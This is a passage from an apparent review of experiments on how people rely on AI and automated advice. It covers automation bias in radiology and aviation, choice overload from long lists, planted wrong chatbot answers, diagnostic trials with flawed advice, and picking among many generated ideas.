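*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

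| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to rate the image correctly, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. At these rates, if 2% of suggestions were wrong, the two groups would differ by only about 3 percentage points overall, so a hospital that tracked only average accuracy could easily overlook how much experience matters when a suggestion is wrong.

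The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how many of the same images the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. A smaller study that Sánchez describes did include unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the system. In both this study and the students' gauge experiment, the absence of a prompt led trained people to miss things they could otherwise find.

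Human advisers may also have this effect. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. Skitka concluded that automation bias is unique to automated settings, but Skitka's experiment compared an automated aid with no aid and had no group with a human assistant who made the same mistakes.

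### Training, experience and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, that both experts and novices show it, and that practice does not overcome complacency. The results of individual experiments are slightly more encouraging about training. In a second study, Skitka had 144 students work in the flight simulation, alone or in pairs, and gave them one of three versions of the instructions. Students told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the 6 wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Students who also learned about automation bias and how omission and commission errors come about followed 2.59.

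None of this training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, probably because people can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the system fails to announce. To catch one, they have to keep watching throughout the session, and a lesson at the start may do little to help them do that.

Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect either. The word appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong, so people could not use it to tell which instructions to doubt, and they could ignore it without consequence. Later researchers tried cognitive forcing functions, which make a user think before accepting an output. Adding a second crew member did not help, although both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring. The second student also had to do multiplication problems, as a stand-in for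 a co-pilot's other duties, so the experiment did not test the effect of a colleague whose only job is to check.

Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more responsible, so this pattern does not show that a stronger sense of accountability would make other pilots more careful. The researchers had not planned the analysis that found it, which makes it weaker evidence than the experimental result.

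### Staged failures and simple outputs

Researchers had to make failures common to observe enough of them. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 of 100 events, the prescribing software misled students in half of the cases where it was active, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. It is hard to know whether these experiments overstate or understate over-reliance. Frequent failures should make people more suspicious, so people using a system that rarely fails might catch an even smaller share of its errors. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation did have this effect. On the other hand, a careless participant could not crash an aircraft or harm a patient, and people may try harder when someone could get hurt.

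The machines' outputs were also much simpler than those of today's AI systems. An alarm, a drug warning or a rating on a scale contains one claim, which a person may be able to refute by checking a single gauge or reference entry. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims and reasons to believe them, which gives a reader more to check but also more chances to notice that something is wrong. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Trials with language models do show how people respond to wrong advice written as prose.

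## Experiments on how many options people are offered

People supervising automation mostly judge one output at a time. In the best-known experiment on choosing from many options, the psychologists Iyengar and Lepper (2000) offered shoppers either 24 jams or 6 at a tasting table in a Californian supermarket. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024) report in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice* that 60% of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller. Of those who stopped, 3% bought jam from the larger display and 30% from the smaller.

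Of all passers-by, 1.8% bought jam at the large display and 12% at the small one. The large display may have attracted more people who were merely curious, which would lower its share of buyers without any overload, but curiosity cannot explain a gap this big. If everyone who would have stopped at the small display had also stopped at the large one and bought at the same rate, 20% of the people at the large display would have bought jam, even if none of the extra visitors did.

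The jam study measured willingness to choose, meaning whether people pick anything at all. Satisfaction with the choice and its quality compared with the other options are separate outcomes. For example, the charity's fundraiser could be delighted with a poor appeal letter, or dislike reading through fifty drafts but still send the best one.

Iyengar and Lepper also found that students offered 6 essay topics handed in an essay more often than those offered 30 (74% against 60%), and their essays were better. The better essays do not show that these students picked better topics, because students may write better after an easier decision. In another experiment, people who picked from 30 chocolates enjoyed choosing more than people who picked from 6, but they were less satisfied with the chocolate.

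### How the reviews fit together

*Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of offering more options was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies. Several conditions seemed to make choice overload more likely, but the researchers found none that was enough to produce it.

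Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) reviewed 99 experiments and concluded that choice overload depends on the circumstances. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026) summarise the review's four conditions in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*. Overload is more likely when the decision is difficult (for instance, because time is short), when the options are hard to compare, when people are unsure what they want, or when they are not committed to choosing anything.

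Both reviews can be right. Suppose larger sets of options discourage people who don't know what they want as much as they help people who do. An even mix of studies on the two groups would average zero, although the number of options mattered in every study. The average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run, so it is a poor guide to any particular decision. Even a condition that makes overload more likely doesn't guarantee it.

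Misuraca and colleagues' newer review of 49 articles gives more detail on these conditions. People choosing among 24 mobile phones showed overload when the phones had no brand names, but not when they had familiar ones. Sorting a large set into groups helped even when the groups were labeled only with letters. Adding attractive options made people less satisfied and less likely to decide, while adding unattractive ones had the opposite effect. People who had to justify their choice preferred smaller sets.

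The review covers only articles that studied such conditions, and it does not calculate an average effect, so it cannot show how common overload is. But fifty AI-written appeal letters would probably meet several of the conditions. The letters have no brands, most are decent, they differ in many small ways, and the fundraiser may have to defend the choice to a director.

### What the standard test can miss

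Some attempts to repeat the early experiments failed. Dean and colleagues argue that this may be because the standard test is too weak. Researchers count how often people take a default, such as buying nothing, and infer overload only if people do so more often with the larger set. But without overload, people should take the default much less often with the larger set, because a larger set is more likely to contain something they like. The test therefore misses any overload too small to outweigh this effect.

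The jam figures illustrate the problem. If 12% of passers-by buy from a display of six jams, and a person's liking for one jam is unrelated to their liking for another, each jam appeals to about 2% of people. About 40% of passers-by should then buy from a display of 24. Even if overload halved this to 20%, the larger display would still sell more. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that treating these likings as unrelated is a strong assumption, since people who dislike jam will probably dislike most of the 24.

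In another of their examples, 23 of the 24 jams are gooseberry, which 10% of people like, and one is strawberry, which everyone likes. Without overload, everyone buys from the full display, but only 10% buy from a small display that lacks the strawberry jam. A researcher comparing the two would detect overload only if more than 90% of people walked away from the full display. Six jams picked at random would leave out the strawberry three-quarters of the time.

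To address this, Dean and colleagues propose testing many small sets and comparing the full set with the one in which people take the default least often. They also propose a stricter test that accounts for differences in taste. Suppose each of three options attracts 20% of people when offered alone, and any two together attract 40%. The options must appeal to different people, so all three together should attract at least 60%. If they attract only 50%, the stricter test detects overload, but the first test misses it because 50% is still more than any pair attracts.

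To try out these tests, the researchers asked 1,832 online workers to choose among amounts of money. The default was 7 points, each worth 50 cents. The 12 alternatives were sums written in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven", and only two were worth more than the default. Each person chose once from the full set and nine times from small sets, each containing the default and one or two sums.

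People kept the default 22% of the time in the full set and an average of 71% of the time in the small sets. A standard comparison would therefore have found no overload. But in 55 of the 78 small sets, no option was better than the default, so keeping it was sensible. In 15 small sets, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full set, and five of these differences remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers estimated that people with consistent preferences would have kept the default at most about 10% of the time in the full set. They also found signs of overload in sets of only three options (the default and two sums).

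This experiment does not show how common overload is, because the researchers deliberately chose a task likely to cause it. When they applied their tests to an earlier experiment with six lotteries and an obviously worse default, they found no overload.

A positive result on the new tests means that people get less from a large set than they could, whereas one on the standard test means that they would be better off with a typical small set. For example, a fundraiser might do better with fifty drafts than with five random ones, and better still with five that a good editor had picked from the fifty.

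### Charities, self-care and online shopping

Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave 2,248 people in Britain £2.50 each to keep or donate over two rounds, with 5 or 40 charities to choose from in each. The longer list raised donations by about 4 pence. Letting people give to several charities instead of one raised donations by about 23 pence. Among people limited to one charity per round, those who saw 40 charities both times were more satisfied than those who saw 5 both times (3.75 against 3.60 on a five-point scale), but they also felt more regret and found the decision harder.

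The researchers had removed some of the usual causes of overload. All participants had given at least £50 to charity in the previous year, and they picked a cause, such as animal welfare, before they saw a list. Anyone who preferred to keep the money could leave at that point. Yeganloo and colleagues contrast their result with an Indonesian experiment by Hilmy and colleagues (2023), in which each possible recipient came with a photograph and a personal story. Donations in that experiment fell as the number of recipients rose from 3 to 8 to 10. Appeal letters take minutes each to read, so choosing among them may be more like choosing among these stories than picking from a list of charities.

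In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, Yeung, Leung and colleagues (2025) offered 652 Chinese-speaking adults one, four or sixteen short mental health exercises. About 25% chose to practise when offered one exercise, 51% when offered four and 56% when offered sixteen. The difference between four and sixteen was not significant, and people in all three groups were about equally satisfied with the exercise they chose. The researchers expected anxious people to do worse with sixteen options but found tentative evidence of the opposite.

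Most of the gain came from having any choice at all, which is compatible with overload in larger sets. Dean and colleagues' argument also makes the similar results for four and sixteen exercises harder to interpret. If each exercise independently appealed to 25% of people, a list of four should have attracted 68% of them and a list of sixteen 99%. Some people presumably didn't want any exercise, which would explain the similar results without overload. But overload could also have cancelled out the benefit of the longer list.

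In a much larger experiment, Long, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied follow-up messages on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba to more than 1.6 million people who had asked a seller about a product but not bought it within five minutes. Each message showed that product, either alone or with one, two or three similar ones. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, people were most likely to click and to buy when the message showed two products. Clicks and purchases fell when it showed three or four, especially for expensive items and during the working week.

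About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from shoppers who never started looking, which the regret model of choice overload also predicts. But these shoppers had not asked for recommendations and could ignore them without consequence. A fundraiser who needs a letter by Friday has to choose something, so for them overload is more likely to lead to a worse choice than to no choice.

### Long lists from ChatGPT

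A chatbot can easily produce a long list. In *Decisions with ChatGPT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies in early 2023 on how people respond to such lists. In the first two, participants imagined asking ChatGPT for popular songs and saw a screenshot of its reply. Average satisfaction rose from 4.32 out of 7 for a list of 3 songs to 4.86 for 30 in one study, and from 4.74 for 3 songs to 5.17 for 60 in the other. In the second study, participants' stated intention to buy one of the songs also rose, from 3.32 to 3.83.

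In the third study, 440 people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto with suggestions from either ChatGPT or a friend who knew the city. They then rated how likely they were to visit the suggested places, again out of 7:

| Places suggested | From ChatGPT | From a friend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 5.80 |
| 70 | 5.28 | 5.24 |

The list of 70 suggestions did best of ChatGPT's lists and worst of the friend's. ChatGPT's 70 suggestions only matched the friend's 70, and the friend's shorter lists did better than any of ChatGPT's. In the fourth study, lengthening the list from 10 places to 60 made no significant difference when the suggestions came from ChatGPT, but it lowered people's intention to visit from 5.16 to 4.36 when they came from a travel website. People therefore seem to tolerate long lists from ChatGPT better than long lists from other sources, but they do not clearly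 prefer them.

The fifth study asked people which source they would consult. When they wanted up to 5 places, 7% chose ChatGPT and 81% chose the friend. When they wanted up to 50, 15% chose ChatGPT and 69% chose the friend. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which reports a general preference for ChatGPT.

Kim and colleagues attribute the favourable response to perceived accuracy, because people tended to rate ChatGPT's longer lists as more accurate. Length is a poor basis for trust, since a system can easily lengthen a list. The participants also never had to work through a list and choose one item, which is when overload should be worst. The studies measured satisfaction and stated intentions. Attitudes may have changed since then, as ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time.

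### Advice from several AI systems

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people each made 50 yes/no predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. For each question, they made a first prediction, read advice and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Every question had two possible answers, so the experiment varied the amount of advice rather than the number of options.

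Each adviser was right in 70% of cases, and participants' first predictions were right in 64%. With three advisers instead of one, average final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Reoffending predictions did not improve significantly. Five advisers gave no significant gain over one on any task. On the dating task, the median participant with either one or three advisers was less accurate than someone who always copied a single adviser would have been.

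The number of advisers did not consistently change how much people relied on them, but agreement among the advisers did. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched when the majority disagreed with their first prediction:

| How the five advisers split | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

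Unanimous panels were highly accurate, so it made sense to follow them more, unlike the agreeing sources in the used-car experiment. But unanimity also led people to abandon correct answers. On the income task with three advisers, people whose first prediction was right kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them and 60% of the time when one agreed. After a 3 to 2 split, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, which may be why five advisers were no better than three.

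Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that people partly treated the majority as evidence and partly conformed to it. Participants reported little pressure from the advisers (averages of 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6), and the number of advisers made no significant difference. But among people with five advisers on the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure switched more often (a correlation of 0.42). Giving a panel of three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

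These advisers were selected to make different mistakes. Five answers from the same chatbot would probably share more of their errors, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence that they were right.

### Satisfaction, willingness and quality

The experiments are easier to compare by outcome:

| Experiment | Satisfaction | Willingness to choose | Quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 or 6 jams | No comparable measure | Much lower with 24 | Not measured |
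| Sums written in words | Not measured | Lower in the full set than consistent preferences would imply | Not the main measure, but the sums have known values |
| 40 or 5 charities | Higher with 40, but so was regret | Slightly larger donations with 40 | Not measured |
| 1, 4 or 16 exercises | Similar for the chosen exercise | Higher with 4 or 16 than with 1 | Not measured |
| 1 to 4 products on Alibaba | Not measured | Highest with 2 | Not measured |
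| ChatGPT's lists | Higher or unchanged with longer lists | Higher or unchanged, but only as stated intentions | Not measured |
| 1, 3 or 5 AI advisers | Not measured | Everyone had to answer | Better with 3 than with 1 on two of three tasks |

Dean and colleagues note that Chernev and colleagues found common measures of overload, such as taking the default, satisfaction and regret, to be highly correlated, which is some reason to use one in place of another. But the charity donors were more satisfied and more regretful with the longer list, and none of these measures shows how good the chosen option was.

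The experiment with written sums comes closest to measuring quality in a large set. The full set contained a sum worth 10 points, so the 22% of people who kept 7 points gave up $1.50 if the computer picked that question for payment. The share of poor choices may be higher, because some of the others may have picked a sum worth less than 7. Appeal letters have no correct answer to check against, but researchers have measured quality independently in experiments with generated designs, where people may favour middling ones.

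## Experiments on accepting or rejecting a single AI answer

A chatbot usually gives fluent reasons for its answer, so a person who doubts the answer has to find the flaw in the reasoning or already know the correct answer. Several teams have planted errors to measure how often people catch them.

### Wrong answers to trick questions

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, asked people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials (one person answering one question). On most trials, people could choose to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer about half the time,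 at random, and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, which 359 people took in a laboratory, those with the chatbot opened it on just over half of the questions. They then followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly in this experiment and in the third, including questions on which they never opened the chatbot:

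| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People with the chatbot in the first experiment were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, against 65 for those without it), and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Still, a chatbot that was wrong about half the time raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51%.

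Across all three experiments, when people opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They overruled it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overruled it but answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

It is unclear how much of the 73.2% the chatbot caused, because some participants would have given the same wrong answer without it. The questions tempt people towards that answer, and people without the chatbot also got more than half of the questions wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm, although it understates the effect on people who read the chatbot's wrong answer.

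Shaw and Nave call following a wrong AI answer "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny only from the fact that a participant followed the wrong answer, so someone who studied the rationale and found it convincing would count as surrendering too. They also count overruling a wrong answer and getting the question right as "cognitive offloading", a term that usually means handing a mental task to an outside aid.

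In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy without the chatbot was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with unlimited time. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3% of questions right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. They followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72% against 75%). However, in the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected and corrected 6.2% of wrong answers, about 12 points less than people with unlimited time.

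In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. These participants overruled 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for other participants, and followed slightly more of its right ones (92% against 88%). They were better at telling good advice from bad, an improvement that most of the training and reminders in the early automation experiments failed to produce. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because it revealed how often the chatbot was wrong. Few office workers find out straight after accepting an answer whether it was correct.

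Payment and feedback helped people even more when they had no chatbot. As a result, wrong advice cost the paid participants about 19 percentage points of accuracy and the unpaid ones about 12. Motivated people were more likely to have had the right answer without the chatbot, so they had more to lose. (The figures without the chatbot in this experiment come from only one question per person.)

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. In Liu and colleagues' computer logs, people who over-relied tended to skip the task instructions and paste whole sections of the chatbot's reply, whereas people who relied less read the task first and edited what they pasted. Both patterns are correlations, so making people read the instructions might not change how they treat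 the answer.

### Fewer "I don't know" answers

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. The main outcome was whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*. Few people write about such details, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know.

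In the first experiment, people who could consult the model declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people who could not. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people who could consult the model declined to answer 3% of the questions, compared with 44% for those who could not.

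The other three experiments also varied whether answers affected pay. When they did, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" earned nothing.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right answers without AI | Right answers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
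| Repeat with reminders of the pay rule, unpaid group | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat with reminders of the pay rule, paid group | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in these three experiments, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the model and 9.2% with it. Only the first experiment measured confidence, which in the unpaid groups averaged 30 out of 100 without the model and 76 with it.

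Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had little reason to expect such bad advice. Under the pay rule, answering makes sense for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong, and the paid participants with the model rated their confidence at 74 on average. They were mistaken to believe the model, but given that belief, answering was reasonable. The results can therefore be explained without the paper's suggestion that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough.

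The fall in right answers is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because it cannot come from participants who would otherwise have written "I don't know". Some participants must have abandoned a right answer, or never tried to remember it, because the model gave a different one.

Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one experiment, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the next. When advice was available, payment also raised the share of questions they answered correctly by 5 to 7 percentage points. Accuracy rose even when the advice appeared automatically, so they must have rejected it more often. Looking up answers elsewhere could explain part of the gain, but the researchers did not record whether people did this.

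The researchers had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" answers, but no experiment supported this. Payment raised the share of these answers by a few points with or without the model, and people with the model still gave far fewer of them than people without it. In the experiment with reminders, the pay rule implies an average loss over six questions of about 36 cents for people with the model and 3 cents for people without it. Larger stakes might have more effect.

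### Doctors with right and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the doctors could see ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

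Experts who did not know which advice a doctor had received scored the doctor's reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Scores averaged 84.9% with the ordinary advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Doctors' top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with the ordinary advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

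Like the mammogram experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. It also had no untrained group. The training may have helped, but it did not prevent the errors.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that made its own mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. In 140 of these, the assistant, built on GPT-4o, transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, these included the right one 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right 57.0% of the time with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not significant.

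In the other 120 consultations, the assistant ran in the background and showed the doctor nothing. The researchers could therefore see how often doctors reached the same diagnosis without its help:

| | Doctor could see the suggestion | Doctor could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 82% | 64% |
| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 57% | 40% |

Doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they saw them, but made the same mistakes 40% of the time when the suggestions were hidden. Seeing the suggestions could therefore account for only the difference of about 17 points, which was not statistically significant in such a small trial. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, all 57% would have looked like over-reliance. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right,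 so there is little sign that doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The assistant seemed to help most with difficult cases and to lower accuracy by about 8 points in the easiest quarter of cases. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors did, so a case where those doctors were merely unlucky counted as difficult, which exaggerates the pattern. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

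In a before-and-after study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 doctors each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. Less experienced doctors improved significantly and specialists did not. When the model's list lacked the right diagnosis, doctors often did no better than before, or did worse. The analysis put these two outcomes in one category, but only doing worse suggests over-reliance, since a list without the right diagnosis is unlikely to help anyone.

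Doctors can also rely on a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with their usual resources, although the model scored higher on its own. The doctors would presumably have done better by accepting more of its advice.

### What makes people accept an answer

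Researchers often attribute over-reliance to the fluency of AI answers. Shaw and Nave think that people treat fluent, confident answers as authoritative, Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may rely on fluency instead of checking, and NEJM Clinician describes a "fluency trap". But none of these experiments varied fluency. The trial in Pakistan, for example, varied whether the advice contained errors. A direct test would give people the same wrong answer in either smooth or clumsy prose.

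These experiments did not vary the machine's stated confidence either. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always presented its wrong answers confidently, with no hedged version for comparison. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied how people's confidence in themselves and in the AI system contributes to decisions to seek and use its advice, rather than the effect of how sure the answer sounds.

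People may also accept an answer because it agrees with what they already think. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiment matched many people's first thought, which may have made them easier to accept. But participants also accepted wrong answers about film details that many of them could not remember, so prior agreement does not seem to be necessary. The two tasks differ in too many ways to show whether agreement helps. An experiment to test this would need to compare wrong answers that match a person's first guess with wrong answers that contradict it.

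Explanations are the only feature tested directly here. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking price in each advertisement was reasonable or too high. Each participant saw 16 advertisements with one of four displays. Every display gave the system's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Some also included separate verdicts based on the photographs and the written specifications, written explanations, or both.

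| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points on average, which was just significant on the planned one-sided test. People followed correct advice more often with an explanation, but they were no better at catching wrong advice. Separate verdicts raised accuracy by about 2 points, which was not significant, and people who saw them caught significantly fewer errors.

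If the two additions helped at all, it was because most of the advice was right. At the measured rates, separate verdicts would have lowered accuracy if more than about 45% of the advice had been wrong. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which AI advice improved people's performance but explanations added no further improvement. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. An explanation may therefore help people catch errors when it contains a visible flaw.

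Every group would have done better by accepting all of the advice, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct. Participants overrode the system in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected a correct verdict. In the groups that saw only the verdict, wrongly rejecting the system's verdicts caused more errors than wrongly accepting them, and in the group with the fullest display it caused slightly more.

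### Planted errors and ordinary use

The main objection to these experiments is that their machines were wrong far too often. About half the advice was wrong in Shaw and Nave's experiments, a quarter in the used-car experiment and nearly all of it in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone with a better assistant would have had more reason to answer.

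The objection is a good one if the question is whether AI does more harm than good. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 14. If these effects stayed the same at other error rates, access to the chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about 64% of its answers were wrong. At an error rate of 5%, the gain would be about 23 points.

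The effects might well change, though, because people may be less suspicious of a chatbot that seldom fails and may consult it more often. The type of error matters too, since a current model is unlikely to answer the bat-and-ball question incorrectly, and the mistakes it does make may be easier or harder to notice than the ones researchers plant.

Planted errors show how people respond to a wrong answer. When researchers randomly assign who sees the error, they can also measure how much harm it causes. This is difficult to study in ordinary use because, if 2% of answers are wrong, someone has to check about 5,000 answers to find 100 errors. An organisation that knows its own system's error rate can multiply it by the rate at which participants in an experiment accepted wrong answers to get a rough forecast. If 2% of answers are wrong and staff accept 73% of those, about 1.5 in every 100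 answers will be wrong and accepted. The forecast is reliable only if staff would treat these errors as the participants treated theirs.

Whether the system does net harm also depends on how serious the errors are and what people would do without it. Cusacovich and colleagues come closer to measuring this, because the assistant itself produced the errors in their study. The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 38% of consultations, but doctors were still more likely to include the right diagnosis when they used it. However, the researchers chose difficult cases and told both groups not to use other diagnostic aids. Doctors who can look things up as usual might gain less from the assistant and might also catch more of its mistakes.

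## Experiments on picking the best of many generated ideas, images and drafts

A fundraiser who picks one of fifty drafts usually never learns how good the others were, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer may later find out that it was wrong. Researchers therefore have independent judges score every option, including the ones nobody picked. Psychologists used this method on human ideas long before chatbots existed, but studies of AI have concentrated on producing ideas rather than choosing among them. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (Li, Padilla and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that people made only limited use of language models to evaluate and select among many ideas.

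### More good ideas, no better picks

In brainstorming, people write down as many ideas as they can and put off judging them. Alex Osborn, the advertising man who popularised the method in the 1950s, expected people with more ideas to choose better ones. People who produce more ideas also produce more good ones (two early studies found correlations of 0.69 and 0.82). Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, tested whether they also choose better ones. Rietzschel's doctoral dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), gives the details.

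Students in Amsterdam suggested ways to improve teaching in their psychology department. Some groups of three worked together in one room. In other groups, the three members worked alone and the researchers pooled their ideas afterwards. Everyone then picked their four best ideas. A trained rater, who did not know how each group had worked, scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility. The table shows the averages for 42 groups:

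| | Members worked alone | Members worked together |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| Good ideas per group (above average on both scores) | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Originality of all ideas | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Originality of the three favourites | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Feasibility of all ideas | 3.69 | 3.94 |
| Feasibility of the three favourites | 3.85 | 3.77 |

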